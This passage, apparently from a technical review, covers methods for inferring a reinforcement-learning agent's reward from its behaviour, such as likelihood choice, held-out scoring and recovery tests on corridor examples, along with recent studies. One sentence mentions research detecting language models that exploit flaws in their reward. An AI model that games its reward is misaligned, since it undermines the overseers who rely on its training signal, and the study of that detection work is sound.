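States that the agent rarely visits are also a problem. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis make the same objection to an early linear programming method that also needs a good estimate of the optimal policy. The problem is most serious when the bound applies to the worst state, because a single unvisited state can then determine the result. Measuring the loss from the starting states, as Kim and colleagues do, reduces the influence of unvisited states. An observer who has the network can avoid the problem altogether by querying it for the greedy action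 in every state.

Even when we know a greedy policy exactly, it can lose a lot of value through one small error. The argmax agent that bumps into the ceiling forever misranks two actions in a single cell, so it never reaches the prize of 10. The true reward satisfies the bound only if ξ is at least 10, which is the most any policy can lose in that corridor.

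## Choosing a likelihood and checking the result

The choice of likelihood depends mostly on the exploration rate ε, whether the agent keeps returning to the same states, and whether the observer can read the network's values.

| What the observer has | Likelihood | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known ε, few repeated visits | ε-greedy with that ε | It is the agent's own rule | Misranking two nearly equal actions counts as a full mistake |
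| Unknown ε above zero, few repeated visits | ε-greedy averaged over ε | It needs only counts of matches and deviations | A wrong goal can look like the goal of a very noisy agent |
| Known ε above zero, frozen network, many repeated visits | ε-greedy with the ranking error drawn once per state | A repeated error counts once | One error that covers many similar states still counts many times |
| ε of zero | Softmax with one choice per state | Repeated visits carry no information | β has no finite best value if the agent never errs |
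| A training log with a known schedule | Mixture with each step's own ε | It separates exploration from swaps between similar actions | One β may not fit both early and late training |
| The network's values | None: compute the reward from the values | The values show how bad each mistake is | Values may be wrong for rarely tried actions |
| No idea how the agent errs | Value-loss bound on the most frequent actions | It assumes no pattern of mistakes | Someone has to choose the bound |

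If the network is frozen but ε is unknown, the observer can estimate ε from how often the agent departs from its usual action when it revisits a state, correcting for random draws that happen to select that action. The table leaves out a softmax at every step because that model suits only agents that actually sample their actions from a softmax.

A mixture without a known schedule has two noise parameters, ε and β, whose effects can be hard to separate from each other or from the rest of the model. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) fits the mixture to people learning by trial and error. It fixes β at 25 and estimates only ε, on the grounds that β trades off with other parameters, such as the learning rate. Fixing β makes the fit stable, but the estimated ε then depends on the value chosen for β.

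### Reading the reward from the network

Bajgar and colleagues build their inference method on the fact that computing a reward from Q-values is much easier than computing Q-values from a reward. The reward for action a in state s is

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max_b Q(s′, b)],

where the average is over the possible next states s′. In cell 3 of the five-cell corridor, going right has a Q-value of 9 and the best action in cell 4 has a Q-value of 10, so the reward for that step is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Going right from cell 4 ends the episode, so its reward is the full 10.

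Bajgar and colleagues have to infer the Q-values from behaviour, but someone with the trained network can put its learned Q-values into the formula. If each value is within 0.1 of the truth and γ is 0.9, the computed reward is within 0.19. The learned values also show the door's gap of 10 in the long corridor, which the agent's actions never show. They are least reliable for actions that the agent seldom tried, and if the network was trained on clipped rewards, the computed rewards will be clipped too.

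Behaviour alone reveals less, whichever likelihood the observer uses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) proves a similar limit for agents that are still learning. It considers a learner whose average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks to zero. An observer can learn to act well by copying whatever the learner last did in each state. But for any method of estimating the reward itself, there is some such learner for which the average error never shrinks. By contrast, a softmax learner whose value estimates converge also reveals how much better one action is than another. A DQN with a constant ε keeps losing reward, so its average loss doesn't shrink to zero, but its choices likewise don't show how large its mistakes are.

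### Held-out log-likelihood

To check a fit, the observer can fit the likelihood and reward to part of the log and compute the average log-likelihood per step on the rest. At the door step of the long corridor, the true ε-greedy rule scores −0.20 nats, the best softmax −1.13 and uniform guessing −1.39. The agent does the same thing 96% of the time, so a softmax that scores this close to guessing has clearly failed.

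When ε is known, the observer knows what score to expect. No model can predict the random draws, so with four actions the best expected average is −0.20 nats per step at ε = 0.05 and −0.05 at ε = 0.01. Over 100 steps at ε = 0.05, the standard error of this average is about 0.08. If the score falls short by much more than that, the reward, the likelihood or the assumed ε is wrong.

A short held-out log may not reveal the failure. In 40 visits to the door cell, there is a 60% chance that the agent never goes through the door. If it never does, a softmax with β = 43.4 scores about −0.14 on average and the true rule about −0.15, so the wrong model looks slightly better. A single passage through the door would lower the softmax's average over the 40 visits by more than 10 nats.

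If the network is frozen, the observer should hold out whole states instead of random steps. Otherwise the same choices appear in both the fitting data and the held-out data, and a model that has only memorised them will score well.

### Why good prediction does not show that the reward is right

Rewards that differ in how bad they make the door can all reach the best possible score of −0.20. The ε-greedy likelihood doesn't depend on the size of the door's gap, and a softmax observer free to choose any reward can match the agent exactly with a gap of 0.1. Testing on more held-out steps from the same corridor can't reveal the error.

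A model can also predict well by relying on something other than the reward. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) simulated ε-greedy agents (ε = 0.1) that chose repeatedly among four options with drifting payoffs. In the condition where only rewards drove the agents' choices, a fine-tuned language model predicted the next choice with an average log-likelihood of −0.39 nats, close to the −0.36 of the true rule.

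Xie then replaced each agent's past rewards with another agent's, leaving its recorded choices unchanged. The log-likelihood fell by 2.07 nats per choice under the true rule but by only 0.19 under the language model. The language model could predict well without using the rewards much because an agent's recent choices already show which option it prefers. Even a version trained without any rewards reached a log-likelihood of −0.48.

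In some conditions, a simple softmax learner predicted worse than the neural networks but responded to the swapped rewards more like the true agent. The models ranked differently in Xie's second task, so this isn't a general advantage of the softmax. These models predicted choices and didn't infer a reward, but an observer can test an inferred reward the same way, by changing something that should matter under that reward and checking whether the prediction still holds. For the corridor, the observer could move the prize and run the agent again, or make it choose between a small penalty and a risk of falling through the door.

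Such a test assumes that the agent pursues the same goal in the changed environment. Brown and Young (2026) give some support for this assumption in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, including unfamiliar ones. They gave each object a score and modelled the chance of choosing one over another as a softmax of the two scores. On pairs left out of the fit, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice 89.7% of the time.

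The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, but not always for the object used in training. An agent trained to reach an object of one shape and colour tended to follow the shape rather than the colour. If a prediction fails in a changed environment, the inferred reward may still describe what the agent was trained on.

### Simulating from the fitted model

The observer can also simulate the fitted model in the environment and compare its mistakes with the agent's, grouped by the size of the action gap. In 1,000 walks through the long corridor, each with 20 ordinary cells and one door cell, the ε-greedy agent makes about 775 mistakes with a gap of 0.1 and goes through the door about 12 times. The best-fitting softmax (β ≈ 33.2) makes about 2,020 of the small mistakes and never goes through the door, although both lose about 202 units of value in total.

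An ε-greedy model fitted to an agent whose learned values keep changing predicts too few mistakes between similar actions and too many serious ones. This pattern is a reason to try a mixture model.

Comparing simulated and real mistakes state by state can also reveal a wrong reward. Suppose the observer wrongly believes the prize is behind the door (goal B), and counts the moves that are wrong under B. With ε = 0.05, a simulated agent makes about 0.8 per walk, whereas the real agent makes about 11. Fitting ε under B makes the totals match, but it spreads the simulated mistakes evenly over all 21 cells. The real agent's apparent mistakes fall almost entirely in the same 11 cells, where it makes one nearly every time.

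Long runs of the same mistake suggest that the agent's errors are systematic. The agent that kept bumping into the ceiling stayed in one cell for 980 steps. Under the true reward and ε = 0.05, a simulated agent would leave that cell after a step or two.

### Recovery on agents with known rewards

The most direct check is to try the method where the answer is known:

1. Pick several rewards, including the leading candidates.
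2. Train agents on each of them with the same code and settings as the agent under study, using several random seeds.
3. Record logs of the same length and kind as the real one.
4. Run the inference on each log and count how often the right reward wins.

An observer who uses a softmax likelihood can pick the wrong reward more often as the log gets longer. Suppose the observer uses β = 43.4 to choose between the true goal, A, and reward C, which has no prize and makes going up the best action at the door. The observer picks C for about 4% of one-walk logs, 12% of 10-walk logs and 72% of 100-walk logs. The error rate rises because a single passage through the door is enough to decide the comparison, and longer logs are more likely to contain one. An observer who tested the method only on short logs would badly underestimate how often it fails on long ones. With the ε-greedy likelihood, the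 observer picks C for about 1% of one-walk logs and almost never for 10-walk logs.

The exploration rate in the test should also match the rate in the log. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) simulates choices from several related models and checks whether model comparison identifies the one that produced each dataset. In one case, the comparison is reliable when a noise parameter is below 0.4, but at higher noise it selects a simpler model that didn't generate the data. A method that works at ε = 0.05 may likewise fail on a log from early training, when ε is usually higher.

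Even if the right reward wins in 20 out of 20 runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). It takes 59 successes in a row to bring that limit down to 5%. The observer should also train a few agents on rewards outside the candidate list. Some candidate will still win for these agents, so they test whether the held-out score and the simulation reveal that the winner is wrong.

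Sometimes nobody can train comparable agents. Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred the preferences of computer attackers from system logs, with no record of what the attackers wanted. They ran two inference methods and measured how closely the results agreed. This is a weaker check because both methods can make the same mistake. On the 21-step corridor history, softmax models with β = 0.40 and β = 43.4 both wrongly select goal B. Comparing a softmax with an ε-greedy likelihood would have revealed the problem.

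### What recent studies have tested

No published study seems to have compared softmax, ε-greedy and mixture likelihoods on logs from DQN agents with known rewards. The closest recent work uses trained networks but assumes a softmax throughout.

Bajgar and colleagues' method, QVIRL, trains a network to output a probability distribution over the Q-values instead of a single estimate. The formula above turns this into a distribution over rewards, so the method doesn't have to solve the decision problem again for each candidate reward. Training makes the logged actions more probable while keeping the rewards close to a prior.

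Bajgar and colleagues generated the demonstrations for two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders, by sampling actions from a softmax over the values learned by a relative of DQN, as they did in the lunar landing and driving tests. The likelihood always used the β that had generated the demonstrations, so none of these tests shows what happens when the agent explores uniformly.

QVIRL does soften its likelihood where it is uncertain. If the difference between two Q-values has variance v, the method in effect replaces β with

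β / √(1 + 3β²v/π²).

With β = 43.4 and v = 1, this is about 1.8, so a passage through the door would count against the true goal by about 18 nats instead of 434. But v shrinks as the log grows, so the penalty rises again.

In 100 random gridworlds, QVIRL's 90% intervals for each state's reward contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier method of the same family. This is a good recovery test of the computation, but it doesn't test the noise model because the simulated experts followed the assumed softmax.

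On Atari, QVIRL's policies scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn. QVIRL's held-out log-likelihoods were much better (−2.09 and −5.19, compared with −12.43 and −8.99), partly because its score averages over its uncertainty and IQ-Learn's doesn't. If these are averages per action, all the methods tested did worse than a uniform guess among the six actions, which would score −1.79. A policy can evidently play well while predicting the expert's individual actions badly. In Pong, some of the six actions do the same thing, so a network can confidently predict the wrong one of two equivalent actions without playing any worse.

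Bajgar and colleagues also tested wrong values of β in gridworlds, using four values for the expert and the same four for the observer. With few demonstrations, it worked best to assume the expert was less reliable than it really was. Overall, they found it safer to underestimate β slightly than to overestimate it. The experts in these tests were softmax agents too.

Other recent studies leave the same gap. Brown and Young's agents learned by PPO, an algorithm that trains action probabilities directly instead of choosing the action with the highest Q-value. Their accuracy figure also tests only which object an agent chose more often, so it is weak evidence of whether mistakes become rarer in the way a softmax predicts. *IR³* (2026) studies language models, which don't act by Q-values either. It reconstructs the goals they acquired from training on human feedback, to find cases where a model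 exploits flaws in its reward.

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards twice, once with the correct model of the bias and once with a softmax at β = 10. In both random decision problems and a driving task, using the wrong model harmed reward inference far more than the differences between biases did. Repeating this experiment with DQN agents and the likelihoods in the table would fill the gap, and it would need little beyond the agents trained for a recovery check.

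### Learning the link from examples

An observer with enough agents whose rewards are known could skip the likelihood and train a network to map behaviour directly to rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. One part of the network summarises the task from a set of recorded episodes, and another uses that summary to predict the reward in a given state. They motivate the approach with Armstrong and Mindermann's (2018) result that behaviour alone can't generally reveal both an agent's reward and how it acts on that reward. The training examples supply the missing information because their rewards are known.

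They tested it on a simulated robot arm and scored each policy by the fraction of the initial distance to the goal that it closed. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and place it at the goal, but the demonstrator only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. Policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator scored zero or less.

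At each step, another set of demonstrators took a random action with a fixed probability and otherwise moved towards the goal, much like an ε-greedy agent. The method still worked well when that probability was 0.87, even from a single demonstration. It also did well with demonstrators that consistently aimed at the wrong place, as long as their movements still identified the goal. On a gridworld benchmark with several kinds of flawed planner, it came close to the highest possible score after training on 5,000 pairs of policies and rewards.

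The amount of data needed depends heavily on the task. The figures below are for demonstrators that circled a wrong position, with 100 demonstrations per task.

| Example tasks | Rewarded states per task | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Schwarzer and colleagues could script their demonstrators, so adding a task took little effort. For a DQN, every example task requires another training run. Eighty runs may be feasible in a gridworld, but 1,280 runs on Atari would take a great deal of compute. The rewarded states take much less to produce, since the observer knows each example's reward function, but they have to cover everywhere a policy might go. Where they didn't, the method sometimes inferred rewards with false peaks that a policy could exploit.

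Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the prediction converges to the average reward given the observed behaviour. That average is the best basis for choosing a policy, but it can misdescribe the agent's goal. If the evidence makes a prize of 10 equally likely to be at the left or right exit, the prediction is 5 at each, which no agent in the examples wanted. The average also depends on how common each reward was among the examples, so the choice of training tasks acts as a prior.

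The guarantee holds only if the agent under study comes from the same distribution as the examples. Suppose all the example agents have ε = 0.01 and the agent under study has ε = 0.05. The network will treat a greedy choice as evidence of about 397 to 1, when the correct figure is 77 to 1, so it will be overconfident. A difference in the learning algorithm can cause larger errors. A network trained only on DQN examples has no data on SARSA agents that avoid a cliff because of their own exploration, so it may infer a nonexistent penalty from the detour.

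A recovery test on more agents like the examples won't reveal such a mismatch. The method also has no likelihood, so the observer can't compute a held-out score or simulate the agent without adding a model of how it acts. The observer can still compare the logs of the agent under study with those of the example agents, to see whether it departs from its usual actions as often as they do and spreads its departures over the other actions in the same way.
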